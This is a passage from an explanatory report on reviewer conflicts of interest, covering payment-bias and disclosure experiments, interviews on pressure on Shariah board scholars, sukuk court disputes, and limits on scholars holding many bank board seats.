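Moore and colleagues then tested whether the form of payment matters. Volunteers in groups of four played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenter their own estimates of the company's value. They earned a bonus if this private estimate was close to $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of finance and accounting professors. Sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

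Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of more work from the client. The bias did not differ detectably between these groups. In another experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the bias appeared even among agents who never met their clients. Sellers' agents in the first payment experiment thought their role had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, but their average valuation was $3.6 million above the experts' figure.

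A flat fee may therefore not be enough if the reviewer still feels that the firm is the client. But the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The agents also had to help one side bargain before they gave a neutral opinion, which is closer to a lawyer's job than to an auditor's. The Gujarat auditors had no such duty to the plant.

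### Forensic experts hired by a side

US courts often rely on psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous an offender is. Lawyers look for experts likely to support their side, so records of real cases cannot show whether being hired changes an expert's opinion. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues deceived 108 practising experts so that they could test this without lawyers choosing the experts.

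The experts received free training in two common scoring systems and returned a few weeks later for what they thought was a real consulting job. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how they met a supposed attorney, who made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at more paid work. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but they all earned $400 and scored the same offenders from the same files.

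One of the scoring systems is a checklist for psychopathy, on which a score of 30 or more is commonly treated as dangerous. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, experts on the prosecution side gave scores about three points higher on average. If one expert from each side were paired at random, the prosecution's expert would score the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, compared with the fewer than 3% expected from ordinary disagreement between experts. The difference between the two sides was smaller on the other scoring system, which leaves less to judgement.

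The researchers later sent the experts their scores. When asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, the experts named groups other than their own. Public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. Asking a Shariah scholar or a member of an AI lab's safety committee whether the fee affects their judgement is unlikely to be much more informative.

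Both sides paid the same amount, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of money. The partisan briefing, the hope of further work and a feeling of being on a team could each have contributed. The experiment does show that choosing reviewers at random is not enough to prevent bias, because the researchers assigned these experts to sides at random and the experts still leaned towards the side they thought they were working for.

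Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, summarise Canadian research that found a similar pattern with the psychopathy checklist. They also describe two sets of experiments that used letters from the defence or the prosecution. The letters made participants partisan in one set but not in the other.

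In one experiment, 159 German psychologists and psychology students judged whether a child's allegation of sexual abuse was credible. Each believed that the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer had appointed them. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but participants who thought they were working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's account than those who thought they were working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

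This is a weaker test than the American one in some ways. More than half the participants were students, their reward was a voucher worth a few euros, and they worked online without meeting an attorney. But it is a reason not to assume that every paid reviewer reaches a partisan verdict, even in an ambiguous case. The experiment also tested a remedy, a table in which participants compared each piece of evidence with several explanations. The table did not significantly change their ratings or how they selected evidence.

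### Telling people about the conflict

Another remedy keeps the payment but requires the reviewer to disclose it. This works only if people estimate how much the conflict has distorted the advice and correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discounted conflicted advice too little. Disclosure could also make the advice worse.

Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives two reasons why advisers might behave this way. They may feel freer to exaggerate once "the audience has been warned". They may also expect people to discount their advice, and exaggerate further to make up for it.

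Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, repeated the result with 97 pairs of people. The adviser in each pair saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled in. The other person saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate how many of the 900 were filled in. That person earned $5 if the estimate was within 10 of the correct number. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by 100 or more.

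Advisers who knew that the other person would learn about this arrangement gave advice that was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 dots for the other advisers. People who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but their estimates were still 100 dots too high, compared with an average error of 14 dots without disclosure.

The researchers then changed one feature of the experiment by letting advisers choose whether to accept the conflict. Advisers who turned it down earned $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate, and those who accepted it earned $10 if the estimate was at least 100 too high.

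| Could advisers turn down the conflict? | Did they have to disclose? | Advisers with a conflict | Average advice too high by | People within 10 dots of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 29 dots | 27% |
| No | Yes | 100% | 92 dots | 13% |
| Yes | No | 63% | 62 dots | 14% |
| Yes | Yes | 33% | 8 dots | 35% |

Disclosure now helped because it led many advisers to turn down the conflict of interest. Most of those who turned it down gave an ethical reason. They earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted earned $3.33. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when it would not be disclosed, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when disclosure was voluntary. In the voluntary version, people were told if their adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made silence look suspicious.

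These results suggest that disclosure rules should distinguish between a reviewer's basic fee and any extra income from the firm. A Shariah scholar paid by a bank cannot avoid the conflict without leaving the board or changing how the board is funded, so disclosing the fee resembles the first dot experiment. But the scholar can refuse a consulting contract from the bank, and having to publish such contracts might lead more scholars to refuse them.

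The evidence on disclosure is unsettled. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. This objection matters more for rules that rely on customers to recognize biased advice than for Sah and Loewenstein's later experiments, where the benefit came mainly from advisers rejecting conflicts of interest.

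The effect of disclosure may also depend on the setting. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increase it where they thought the norm was self-interest. Religious scholars may well hold a strong norm of putting clients first, but nobody in these experiments was ruling on religious law. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found in six experiments that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests.

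### Judgements that no instrument can check

A college in Gujarat could check a reading by comparing it with one from a second instrument in the same chimney, but no measurement can show whether a bank's late-payment charge amounts to interest under another name.

Some of the questions a Shariah board decides have answers that others can check. When a bank resells a car, for example, the sale documents should show whether the bank owned it first, and a backchecker could examine a random 20% of the files. An outsider can likewise repeat an AI lab's test for dangerous abilities, although the result will not settle how much risk is acceptable.

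For the remaining questions, a second opinion can reveal disagreement but cannot prove an error. Murrie and colleagues could measure the effect of who evaluators thought had hired them without knowing how dangerous the offenders really were, because the two groups of evaluators had the same files and differed only in that belief. A regulator could use a similar design, sending each of 200 product files to two scholars and choosing at random which one the bank pays. If the bank-paid scholars approved 90% of the products and the others 75%, the source of payment would account for roughly 15 percentage points. The regulator still would not know which approvals were wrong, and the stricter scholars might be making more mistakes.

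Paying scholars for accuracy would be much harder. A Gujarat auditor's best chance of matching the backcheck was to measure the pollution properly. But a scholar offered a bonus for agreeing with a second scholar could earn it by predicting the other's opinion, and would lose it by giving a sound but unusual ruling.

Random assignment and payment from a central pool do not depend on a true reading, so ethical reviews could use them too. How much they would help is uncertain. The forensic experts were more partisan on the scoring system that left more to judgement, and Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises research suggesting that weak evidence also allows more partisanship. Ethical questions often leave much to judgement, but so did the German abuse case, where the ratings did not differ significantly. Someone would also have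 to act on the verdicts, as Gujarat's regulator did when it cut off a plant's electricity.

Disclosure is probably less useful for ethical verdicts than for estimates. Someone who knows that an adviser profits from high estimates can adjust them downward. A product approval has no number to adjust, so customers who learn that an Islamic bank pays the scholars who approved its product must either trust the approval or ignore it. Islamic banks usually pay their own scholars, so the disclosure would not help customers choose between banks either.

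## Interviews and court disputes about Shariah boards

The evidence about Shariah scholars comes mostly from interviews with scholars, bankers and regulators, and from a few public disputes over products that scholars had approved. None of the experiments above involved Shariah scholars.

### Ullah's study of three banks

Ullah's doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Fatwa Repositioning* (2012), examines how managers and scholars dealt with each other at three banks in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. In the thesis, Case I is a bank that was Islamic from the start, Case II is a conventional bank with some Islamic branches, and Case III is a conventional bank that converted fully to Islamic banking. Ullah also interviewed officials at a banking regulator.

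Ullah started without a hypothesis and used each round of interviews to decide whom to approach next, a method called grounded theory. Ullah interviewed scholars first, then managers, employees, customers and regulators. Ullah reports more than 50 interviews, but an appendix lists 45, including six repeat interviews. Of the 45, 16 were with managers, 14 with people on the Shariah side, eight with customers and seven with regulators. Most of the Shariah people quoted were in-house advisers, researchers and department heads, who deal with managers far more often than Shariah board members do.

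Ullah found that managers and scholars continued to contest how Islamic a product would be after it was approved. Managers needed a fatwa to sell anything, so they accepted some of the scholars' conditions. They then tried to undo these concessions by asking for a more lenient ruling or following the existing one loosely. Scholars meanwhile tried to tighten rulings they had already given. Ullah concluded that scholars formally had the final say over products but generally did not control whether the bank complied with Islamic law.

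The head of risk management at Case I explained why managers might treat scholars differently from others who can say no. A bank can lose a lot of money by ignoring its risk department, but it suffers no direct financial loss if its Shariah adviser approves a product that breaks Islamic law. The chief executive therefore often asks the adviser to "find ways".

### How managers put pressure on scholars

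A bank can influence its Shariah board through its choice of scholars, and if it appoints lenient ones, it may never need to threaten them. At the banks Ullah studied, management or the board of directors nominated the scholars, and the shareholders or the central bank then approved them. The head of Islamic banking at Case II said that banks would like to appoint lenient advisers.

Some managers did make threats. After an adviser at Case II rejected a product, the bank's president called and wanted a positive answer within five minutes. The adviser said that the answer would be the same in five minutes, and that he or she had job offers from other banks in the drawer. In the approval inequality, dismissal costs such an adviser little, because another bank would soon replace the fee.

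The same adviser said that managers had threatened to close the bank's Islamic business. This threat can influence even a scholar who does not care about the fee, because someone who believes in Islamic banking may approve a doubtful product to keep the business alive. A regulator can protect a scholar's term of office, but that does not remove the threat, because the banks were free to close their Islamic branches. The threat is most believable at a bank like Case II, which could continue its conventional business, although Ullah thought managers were unlikely to carry it out.

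Managers can also avoid refusals by giving scholars less to review. Regulators did not always require a full-time adviser, and some advisers came in once a week for a few hours and signed the papers waiting for them. Where the law did not require a Shariah board, a bank could do without one, though Ullah thought a bank was more likely to keep the board for its reputation and hold fewer meetings. Alkhamees (2016), in *Regulatory and Critical Governance Issues in The Contemporary Islamic Finance Industry*, mentions boards that might go a year without a meeting or a decision.

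Avoiding an audit benefits a bank more directly, because the bank keeps profits it might otherwise have to give to charity. The head of the Shariah department at Case III said some banks had no audit division because "they want some space".

Evidence of fatwa shopping was harder to find. None of Ullah's respondents admitted to it, and Ullah inferred that it existed partly from the way they talked. The bluntest account in the thesis comes from a BBC article in which an investment banker in Dubai described phoning one scholar after another and offering money until someone approved the product. Ullah thought this account gave an exaggerated picture of the industry.

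A bank with its own Shariah board cannot easily shop for fatwas in this way, because its board has to approve each product. Respondents thought shopping was more likely where a bank bought its fatwas from consultancies, which compete for clients. One Shariah department head said that some scholars owned consultancies under contract to banks whose Shariah boards they chaired.

Even a single reviewer can choose among differing opinions, because Islamic law has several schools. A credit officer at Case I said that under pressure from managers, the Shariah department might rely on the Shafi'i school to approve something that the Hanafi school forbids. Borrowing from another school can be legitimate, but if a department does so only when managers push, the bank gets much of the benefit of fatwa shopping without having to find another reviewer.

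### Why scholars can refuse

Qualified scholars were scarce, and the adviser with the job offers knew it. A scholar could also badly harm a bank by denouncing it, since many depositors judged the bank by the names on its Shariah board. One depositor told Ullah that the bank was "100% Shari'a compliant" because famous scholars worked there. Managers therefore had reason to keep departing scholars happy. But an adviser said that scholars rarely spoke out after resigning, because people would ask why they had worked for the bank.

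Many scholars said they feared God's judgement more than management's. The head of the Shariah department at Case I said that issuing a fatwa meant "signing on behalf of Allah". Ullah considered this fear the main reason scholars stayed strict, and thought few would invent a ruling for money. Its influence is hard to test in an interview, since few scholars would tell a researcher that they cared more about their salary. Ullah also recognised that scholars might give less weight to reward or punishment in the next life than in this one, much as an auditor may give too little weight to a distant penalty.

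Criticism from other scholars was a more worldly deterrent. Some scholars outside the industry thought that Islamic banking was not really Islamic, and those inside it did not want to give them more grounds for criticism. A researcher at Case II said that the Shariah staff took extra care because bank documents might reach these critics. Colleagues inside the industry might also condemn a bad ruling, but scholars were reluctant to contradict their former teachers, even when they thought the teachers were wrong.

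The most persuasive evidence of independence is that scholars sometimes cost their banks money. An operations manager at Case II said the bank had recently given "a huge amount of profit" to charity because of a minor Shariah problem in a transaction. The head of the Shariah department at Case I knew of institutions where the Shariah board had asked the chief executive to dismiss managers for misrepresenting information. A few scholars had resigned rather than approve products they thought were wrong, and one member of Case II's Shariah committee refused pay because of doubts about the bank's compliance.

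In Pakistan, the regulator gave advisers a term of at least three years and let them complain to it about management. Several respondents there thought the rules made fatwa shopping very difficult. Yet Ullah considered the arrangements at the two UAE banks stronger than those at Case II, even though the UAE had no separate rules for Shariah boards at the time. Ullah thought this was because the UAE banks' owners cared more about Islamic law and needed other ways to win customers' trust, while Case II did only what the rules required. Three banks are too few to separate the effect of the owners from that of the rules.

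### Interviews in the Gulf, Bangladesh and Malaysia

Al Mannai and Ahmed, in *Exploring the Workings of Shari’ah Supervisory Board in Islamic Finance*, interviewed 13 members of Shariah boards in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE between December 2015 and March 2016. These scholars were franker than Ullah's about the fear of losing a seat. Shareholders usually made the formal appointment, but the board of directors chose the candidates, and shareholders rarely knew the scholars or questioned the choice. One scholar said that nobody could be independent if they felt that refusing a product meant "ma'salama", or farewell. Another said that members who denied any effect on their independence were "kidding ourselves".

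Some of the Gulf scholars had no written contract. One described an arrangement in which the directors decided what to pay and the scholars did not know the amount in advance, because the payment counted as a gift. Under such an arrangement, a bank could cut a scholar's pay after an unwelcome ruling without breaking any agreement. Several scholars wanted the central bank to be more involved. One suggested requiring its approval for every dismissal, and another suggested allowing a scholar whose contract was not renewed to address the shareholders.

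The Gulf scholars also worried about their sources of information inside the bank. Most Shariah boards relied on an internal Shariah department to check whether staff followed their rulings, but management often controlled that department's appointments and salaries. Bank employees sometimes gave the scholars a misleading description of a product, or launched one without asking because they thought it was similar enough to an approved one. A board that was willing to refuse products could therefore still approve one because it had been misinformed.

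Ullah's respondents thought fatwa shopping was most likely at consultancies. But one of the Gulf scholars, who worked through a Shariah firm, thought the firm made its board more independent because it had enough staff to audit transactions itself and did not have to trust the bank's employees. Both views may be right, since a firm with its own auditors is harder to mislead but still has to keep its clients.

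*Independence and effectiveness of Shariah supervisory board of Islamic banks* (Alam and Miah, 2021) draws on interviews in Bangladesh with Shariah board members, central bank executives and experts on Islamic banking. Most of them said the boards had no power. In some cases the members were not independent because the directors had chosen them, and boards depended on management to carry out their decisions. Some banks ignored the central bank's guidelines on choosing members, so rules did not guarantee the protection that Ullah's respondents described in Pakistan.

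The Malaysian evidence is more encouraging. In *Independence from the perspective of the Shari'ah committee*, Zainal Abidin, Mat Yasin and Zainal Abidin (2020) interviewed 13 Shariah committee members, each from a different institution, between March and August 2019. Eleven were Shariah scholars. The interviewees thought that competence, personal character, an engaged board of directors, a good committee chair and accountability to God helped protect their independence.

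Malaysia's close regulation of Shariah committees may explain some of the difference, and so may the choice of interviewees and questions. The Malaysian study asked committee members how they protected their independence, while the Bangladeshi study also interviewed officials and experts who weren't board members and so had no position of their own to defend. At least one of the Gulf boards' problems also occurs in Malaysia. Zainal Abidin and colleagues cite earlier research on two Malaysian institutions where the committee left compliance reviews to the bank's own officers and then approved their findings.

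### How common is capture?

Interviews can show how a manager might put pressure on a scholar, but not how often it works. A sample of 13 is too small for that, even if the researcher picks people at random. If one in five scholars had received a threat of dismissal, a random sample of 13 would include none of them about one time in 18.

These samples were not random. Alam and Miah found some of their respondents through other respondents, who may have suggested people with similar views. Studies that interview serving board members also leave out scholars whom banks dismissed or never appointed because they seemed too strict.

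People may also find it easier to report other people's lapses than their own. An adviser at Case II had never seen anyone invent a fatwa with little basis in Islamic law, but thought scholars less concerned about the afterlife might do it. The forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' study likewise thought other groups were the biased ones. Several respondents may have heard about the same incident, so frequent mentions of a lapse don't show that it was common.

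Measuring capture would require counting what the boards refused or changed. Ullah cites a magazine report that boards eventually approved almost all proposals after modifications, which sometimes only replaced English terms with Arabic ones. This would suggest capture if the changes were cosmetic, but a board that made managers fix every bad product would also approve nearly everything.

### Usmani's criticism of sukuk

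Public disputes at least concern particular products that anyone can examine. Many of these disputes involve what Alkhamees calls creative compliance, which follows the letter of Islamic law but not its objectives.

The most far-reaching dispute was about sukuk, certificates that give investors a share in an asset or business. Suppose investors put $100 million into a venture run by a company and expect to earn 6% a year. If the venture earns 8%, the company keeps the extra 2% as a bonus. If it earns 4%, the company lends the investors the missing 2%. At the end, it buys back their share for $100 million, whatever the share is worth by then. The investors own part of a business on paper, but as long as the company can pay, they receive the same money as lenders charging 6% interest.

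In 2007 Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani scholar, said that about 85% of sukuk did not comply with Islamic law, mainly because of such promises to buy back at face value. The arranging banks' own Shariah scholars had approved these sukuk. Usmani's opinion was unusually influential because he chaired the Shariah board of the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a standard-setter in Bahrain.

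AAOIFI's board largely agreed with him in a statement in February 2008. A company managing a venture for investors could no longer promise to buy their share at face value, though it could promise to pay the market price. It also could not promise to lend them money when profits fell short. The board allowed some buy-backs at face value when a company was leasing the asset from the investors. It told scholars to check the contracts and how firms carried them out, in addition to approving the structure.

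In this case, many boards were lenient in the same direction, which helped the companies that paid them. In *Sukuk and Their Contemporary Applications*, Usmani wrote that scholars had allowed some doubtful practices to help Islamic banks get started when there were few of them, and that the industry should now move on. He did not say that banks had bought the approvals. Ullah's respondents described the same excuse a few years later. A scholar who makes such a concession may sincerely want to help Islamic banking, but concessions meant to be temporary can last as long as banks find them profitable.

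### Goldman Sachs's sukuk programme

In 2011 the American bank Goldman Sachs registered a programme to sell up to $2 billion of sukuk certificates. Dar Al Istithmar, a Shariah consultancy in London, had approved it. Critics in the Islamic finance industry mainly objected that Goldman might use the money for ordinary lending at interest, and that investors might trade the certificates above or below face value. The certificates represented a debt, and many scholars forbid trading debts except at face value.

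No court or standard-setter ruled on the dispute. Goldman sold no sukuk under the programme, and in 2014 it sold $500 million of sukuk with a different structure.

The argument about trading looks like honest disagreement, because scholars in Malaysia have long been more permissive about trading debts than most scholars in the Gulf. The dispute over how Goldman would use the money was about a fact, which an auditor could have checked after the sale. The public record does not show whether Goldman asked other scholars first, so it neither proves nor rules out fatwa shopping. It does show that outside criticism can matter when the documents are public, and in this case the criticism came before any investor had bought a certificate.

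### Companies that disowned their own products

Alkhamees notes that even where the law requires a bank to have a Shariah board, it may be unclear whether the board's decisions are binding or only advisory. In Egypt, the law that set up one Islamic bank gave its Shariah board the power to make a binding choice of arbitrator in some disputes. The country's Supreme Constitutional Court struck down the provision because it denied people their right to go to court.

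English judges have heard cases in which firms attacked Shariah approvals they had once relied on. Investment Dar, a Kuwaiti company, took roughly $10 million from Blom Developments Bank of Lebanon under an agency agreement that required it to invest the money and pay Blom an agreed return. Investment Dar's own Shariah board had approved the agreement. When the company failed to pay and Blom sued, it argued that the agreement was really a loan at interest. Its constitution forbade business that broke Islamic law, so it said it had never had the power to sign.

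In 2009 the High Court in London found this argument strong enough to need a trial, at least on the promised return, but did not decide whether the agreement complied with Islamic law. Either Investment Dar's scholars had approved a disguised loan, or the company was rejecting a sound ruling to avoid a debt. The lawsuit is poor evidence of capture in both cases, because it does not show why the scholars approved the agreement. It does show that a firm may value a fatwa when raising money and dispute it when the money has to be repaid.

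In 2017, a few months before it had to repay investors, the UAE energy company Dana Gas said that interpretations of Islamic finance had changed and that its sukuk, worth $700 million, were now unlawful in the UAE. Shariah advisers had approved the certificates when the company restructured its debts in 2013. Dana offered to exchange them for new certificates that paid less than half as much.

The High Court in London ruled in November 2017 that Dana's promise to buy back the investors' share was valid under English law, which governed that part of the deal. The judge did not have to decide whether the sukuk complied with Islamic law. Dana settled with its investors the following year.

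Dana stood to gain from declaring its own sukuk unlawful, so its change of mind is weak evidence that the advisers had been wrong. Stronger evidence is that the sukuk relied on the kind of buy-back promise that AAOIFI had rejected five years before the advisers approved the sukuk. The advisers almost certainly knew of the objection, but they may have sincerely disagreed with it, and AAOIFI's standards were not compulsory for Islamic banks in the UAE when Ullah was writing in 2012. Capture would be a more convincing explanation if the same advisers had rejected such promises in principle but accepted them from clients who insisted.

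## Scholars who sit on many Shariah boards

Ullah's interviews suggested that advisers with other job offers can more easily refuse a bank. By the late 2000s, a few scholars had accepted dozens of board seats. Losing one client would hardly have hurt them, but many rival firms relied on the same few people.

### The 2009 count

The best-known count of board seats is *Shariah Scholars in the GCC* (2009), by the consultancy Funds@Work. Funds@Work went through every registered financial company in the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), picked out those that offered Islamic products, and took their scholars' names from annual reports, news and other sources. It also looked for positions in other countries. By 1 September 2009 it had found 176 scholars holding about 956 positions.

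Five scholars held about 30% of these Shariah board positions. Nizam Yaquby had 77, Abdul Sattar Abu Ghuddah had 72, Mohamed Elgari had 64, and two others had 37 each. Ten scholars held 46% of the positions in the Gulf.

Funds@Work called the 30% a minimum, because some scholars also advised banks through consultancies. But a scholar can have fewer clients than positions. The count included subsidiaries, which tended to use the same scholars as the rest of their group, so a scholar could hold ten positions in one banking group and effectively have one client. It also included standard-setters and industry associations.

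People in the industry often said that banks shared scholars because there were too few. Funds@Work disagreed, noting that 26 of the 51 scholars in Bahrain held only one position, while six held almost half of the country's positions. Many people with some board experience might therefore have taken on more work, although these figures do not show whether they wanted to or could judge a complicated product. Wright (2006), in *The Shariah scholar cartel*, reported that plenty of people had studied Islamic law, but few of them also understood financial instruments and had worked with banks.

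Fame probably mattered too. One Malaysian banker told Wright that banks knew which names they needed for a product to be respected internationally. A less famous scholar might have been just as competent but attracted fewer customers.

### Later counts

In the newest detailed count, *How diverse are Shariah supervisory boards of Islamic banks?*, Kachkar and Yilmaz used 2019 data and found 428 scholars at 238 banks in 52 countries. About 85% of the scholars had one seat, and the busiest had 17. The table compares their count with two by Funds@Work.

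| Year and source | Coverage | Scholars | Seats | Share held by the ten busiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Funds@Work | Financial firms and related bodies in the Gulf | 138 | 755 | 46% |
| 2010, Funds@Work | Islamic financial institutions in 28 countries | 280 | 1,141 | 39% |
| 2019, Kachkar and Yilmaz | Fully Islamic commercial banks in 52 countries | 428 | 522 | 14% |

Concentration may have fallen, but these figures cannot show by how much, because each count covers different firms. Kachkar and Yilmaz left out insurers, investment companies and the Islamic branches of conventional banks. Many of the banks they included published no names, and some of the study's totals are slightly inconsistent.

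A worldwide average can hide how concentrated Shariah board seats are in the Gulf. *A canary in a Coalmine!* (Virk, Nawaz and Molyneux, 2022) covers 47 Islamic banks there from 2007 to 2017. Twenty prominent scholars held about half of the Shariah board seats at these banks, and 72% in one year.

### What sharing scholars might change

The most obvious problem is lack of time. If 77 boards each met four times a year, a scholar who sat on all of them would have 308 meetings, or more than one every working day. Some meetings would cover several companies in a group, and assistants can do much of the reading. Still, Wright needed 21 calls, emails and faxes to arrange an interview with Elgari, who agreed that there "has to be a maximum" number of boards and thought he had reached his own. A scholar this busy has to rely more on what the bank's staff say about a product, and some of the Gulf scholars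 in Al Mannai and Ahmed's study had found such descriptions misleading.

Advising rival clients can also create a conflict of interest. Elgari told Wright that he had once advised two banks that were separately developing almost the same product. The work took nine months, and he gave neither bank any hint about the other. He told the story as an example of discretion, but the banks had to take that discretion on trust. A scholar who had approved the first bank's product might also find it awkward to reject the second's.

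In a discussion published by Islamic Finance News, the analyst Farida Kee Illias argued that retail banks had little to fear from leaks by scholars they shared with rivals, because their products were so similar. She thought investment banks should not share scholars with rivals, because they compete by inventing new products.

A scholar with many clients depends less on each one, which is the main benefit of holding many seats. Wright heard estimates of $150,000 to $250,000 for an international bank's retainer, and losing that much might badly hurt a scholar with no other client. But extra seats protect a scholar only if the other banks do not punish strictness too heavily, as the approval inequality showed.

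Taqi Usmani's career shows that a scholar with several clients can be strict in public. Funds@Work found that he held nine positions outside the Gulf in 2009, two years after he said that most sukuk broke Islamic law. *Setting 'Other' Standards* (Bassens, Derudder and Witlox, 2011) reports that sukuk sales in the first half of 2008 were 40% lower than a year earlier. The credit crisis probably caused part of the fall, but Usmani's criticism clearly threatened a profitable business. He was unusually eminent, so a less famous scholar might not have kept as many seats after saying the same thing.

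When banks share scholars, their rulings may also be more consistent. Bassens and colleagues describe scholars who sit on several boards as setting and spreading standards across the industry. A Dubai official told Wright about a study that had found 96% agreement among rulings over ten years. This consistency benefits customers if the shared reading of the law is sound, but if it is too lenient, every bank the scholar advises makes the same mistake.

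When a small group of scholars sits on many boards, banks have fewer independent opinions to shop among. GlobalCapital's *Scholars in demand* reports that several top banks frequently shared a whole group of scholars, so their boards were almost the same. In 2009, Yaquby held 35 of the 195 board positions in Bahrain. If the boards there had three members on average, he sat on more than half of them. A bank he refused would have had fewer other scholars to ask, but approvals from several banks' boards might all have reflected his opinion.

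Overlap was less common in a wider sample. *The impact of proximity within elite corporate networks* (2023) covers 140 Islamic financial institutions in 16 countries from 2011 to 2015. Its figures for 2015 imply that about 7% of possible pairs of institutions shared at least one scholar. Boards in the Gulf and Britain made up most of the densest part of the network, while those in Malaysia and Indonesia were mostly at its edge or in separate networks.

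### Studies of profit, risk and disclosure

Most studies of shared scholars have measured how well the firms performed financially. Their results conflict:

- Gözübüyük, Kock and Ünal (2020), in *Who appropriates centrality rents?*, studied a network of 367 scholars and 396 institutions in 31 countries. Firms whose scholars were better connected performed worse, though less so where government regulation was stronger. They argue that such scholars make a firm look legitimate but also neglect their work and leak information. Ünal also founded Funds@Work.
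- *The impact of proximity within elite corporate networks* compared institutions with themselves over time. The number of other institutions with which a firm shared scholars had no significant effect on its return on assets, which is profit divided by total assets.
- Virk and colleagues found that Gulf banks with a larger share of the 20 prominent scholars on their boards had higher returns on assets and higher market values. When one of these scholars also chaired the board, the link with market value became less favourable, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.
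- Nomran and colleagues, whose work Kachkar and Yilmaz summarise, studied 25 banks in Malaysia and Indonesia. Shared scholars went with better performance at large banks but not at small ones.

The network study also found that returns rose and then fell as an institution got closer to the rest of the network. This result is hard to interpret because the closeness formula gives nearer institutions a higher score, but in the table notes, a lower score means nearer.

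None of these researchers could assign scholars to banks at random. A profitable bank can afford famous scholars, so their presence may result from its success rather than cause it.

Even a randomised study of profits would not show whether sharing scholars makes banks more faithful to Islamic law. As the car example showed, a bank can earn more when its scholars are lenient, so sharing scholars could raise profits by making boards more lenient. Virk and colleagues similarly suggest that managers may prefer familiar scholars because it is easier to get new products approved. But strict rulings can also attract devout customers, so higher profits do not prove leniency either. Virk and colleagues want future studies to test how well Shariah boards do their job.

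Risk is also an imperfect measure of oversight. Kachkar and Yilmaz summarise Alman's study of 82 banks in 13 countries, which found that banks took more risk when their boards included top-ranked scholars with several seats. AlAbbad and colleagues found a similar pattern for busy board members at 70 banks in 18 countries. Khalil and Taktak studied 67 banks in 20 countries and found that shared scholars had no significant effect on financial soundness. But a bank may take more risk because it really shares profits and losses with its customers, as Islamic law encourages, instead of using a disguised loan.

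Disclosure is closer to a Shariah board's job, but the evidence is thin. Kachkar and Yilmaz report that Dahlifah and Sunarsih found no significant link between shared scholars and what banks disclosed about their compliance with Islamic law. Meutia and colleagues found a link between shared scholars and social reporting at 13 Islamic banks and 21 Islamic business units in Indonesia. Both studies measure what banks publish, and a bank that fails to buy a car before selling it to a customer can still publish a long report. Rechecking transactions at banks with busy and less busy scholars would be more informative, because it would show how many violations each board had missed.

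### The argument over limits

In 2005 Malaysia barred scholars from sitting on the boards of more than one Islamic bank. Members of the central bank's own Shariah board could not serve any bank. Wright found that people in Malaysia mainly described the limit as a way to bring in new scholars and rarely mentioned conflicts of interest. In the Islamic Finance News discussion, the economist Rodney Wilson also gave the need for new scholars as a reason, and added that nobody could give several boards enough time. He thought two or three boards might be acceptable but more than four would be excessive.

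The limit was unpopular in the Gulf. Majid Dawood, who headed a company that advised banks on Shariah, told Wright that the limit was a restrictive practice that could stop someone from earning a living. Elgari saw no reason for it except to encourage new scholars.

The standard-setter AAOIFI later began drafting its own limit, along with rules on scholars' shareholdings. At a conference in Bahrain, Yaquby said there was "no need to limit the number of boards", according to a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. He said lawyers and accounting firms worked for several banks without facing the same criticism, and scholars deserved the same treatment as other professionals.

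As with accountants and lawyers, having several clients does not by itself make a Shariah scholar dishonest. But an accounting firm with too much work can hire more accountants, while a bank that appoints a famous scholar wants that scholar's own judgement. Lawyers also mainly advise their clients, whereas a Shariah board's approval is meant to reassure the public.

Elgari, whose name the report spells Al Qari, objected at the same conference on different grounds, saying that a degree in Islamic law was not enough to qualify someone for a bank's board and that junior scholars needed to learn from senior ones. This is a good reason to train people before imposing a strict limit, but a weaker reason to have no limit, because junior scholars eventually need seats and senior scholars already hold many of them.

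Yaquby and Elgari both belonged to AAOIFI's Shariah board and would have lost seats under a strict limit. Bankers told Reuters that scholars were unlikely to cut their own income unless central banks forced them to. Muddassir Siddiqui, a scholar and lawyer, agreed that the change had to come from a body that could impose rules.

### Limits in force

National regulators have since imposed limits. According to Islamic Bankers' *The New Shariah Governance Policy Document (2019)* (2019), Malaysia's current policy still lets a scholar serve only one bank, but also permits a seat at an Islamic insurer and one at a "prescribed institution", a category for development banks. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Standard Re. Shari'ah Governance for Islamic Financial Institutions* (2020) limits how many boards a scholar may sit on, both in the country and worldwide. Pakistan's rules are looser than the headline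 of ProPakistani's *New SBP Guidelines Restrict Shariah Board Members to Single Islamic Bank* (2024) suggests. Kachkar and Yilmaz report that Indonesia introduced its limit in 2009.

| Country | Most seats a scholar may hold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | One bank, one Islamic insurer and one prescribed institution | No more than nine years at the same bank |
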